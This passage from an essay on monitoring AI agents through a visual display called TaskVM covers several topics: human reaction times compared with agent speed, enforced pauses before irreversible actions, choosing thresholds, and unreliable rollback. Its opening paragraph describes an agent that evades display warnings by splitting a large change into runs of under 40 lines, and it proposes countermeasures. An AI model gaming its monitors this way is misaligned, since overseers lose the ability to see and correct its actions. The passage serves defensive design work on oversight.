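An agent might also learn to avoid setting off warnings on the display, especially if its developers trained it to stay within the displayed limits. For example, it could split a large change into several runs, each under 40 lines. Measuring all of a project's runs together would counter that trick. The saved copy, the original tests and the record of edits must also be stored where the agent cannot change them.

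### Agents faster than their supervisors

Simkute and colleagues cite a study of stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow the trades in real time, so they monitored them at a higher level of abstraction. Interpreting that information took extra effort, and they missed more trades while doing it. A display that condenses a run into one shape could cause a similar problem, because users may still need time to work out what the shape means.

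People also need time to act. Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 85 seconds to intervene with TaskVM. An agent that acted every five seconds would complete 17 more actions in that time. In the illustration, the edits passed their limit by action 40, and the agent had overwritten the invoices by action 48. At that pace, those eight actions would take about 40 seconds, so a user who responded to the spike at action 40 would have been too late.

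The software therefore has to enforce the limits as well as display them. It could pause the agent when any corner reaches the dashed line and ask the user before every irreversible action. In the example, the run would have stopped at the 40th outside line, before the agent touched the invoices. TaskVM supports part of this. A pause takes effect at the next step, and if the user changes the goal, TaskVM discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old one. It does not recall an action that has already been sent.

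Enforcing limits brings back the problem of choosing a threshold. A limit of ten lines would interrupt many sound repairs, and one of 500 would stop very few bad ones. The continuous display makes this easier, because a user who has watched ordinary runs knows how large the shape usually gets and can set the limits accordingly. When the agent pauses, the shape also shows why, and whether the run reached the limit gradually or all at once.

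Pausing before irreversible actions works only if the software classifies them correctly. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but an untested backup may not work. In TaskVM, rollback was the hardest function to make reliable. In 18 additional difficult tests, the only failure occurred when a timing conflict with a confirmation window blocked a rollback. Wrongly labeling an action "reversible" could do more harm than showing no label, because the user may rely on the label when approving the action.
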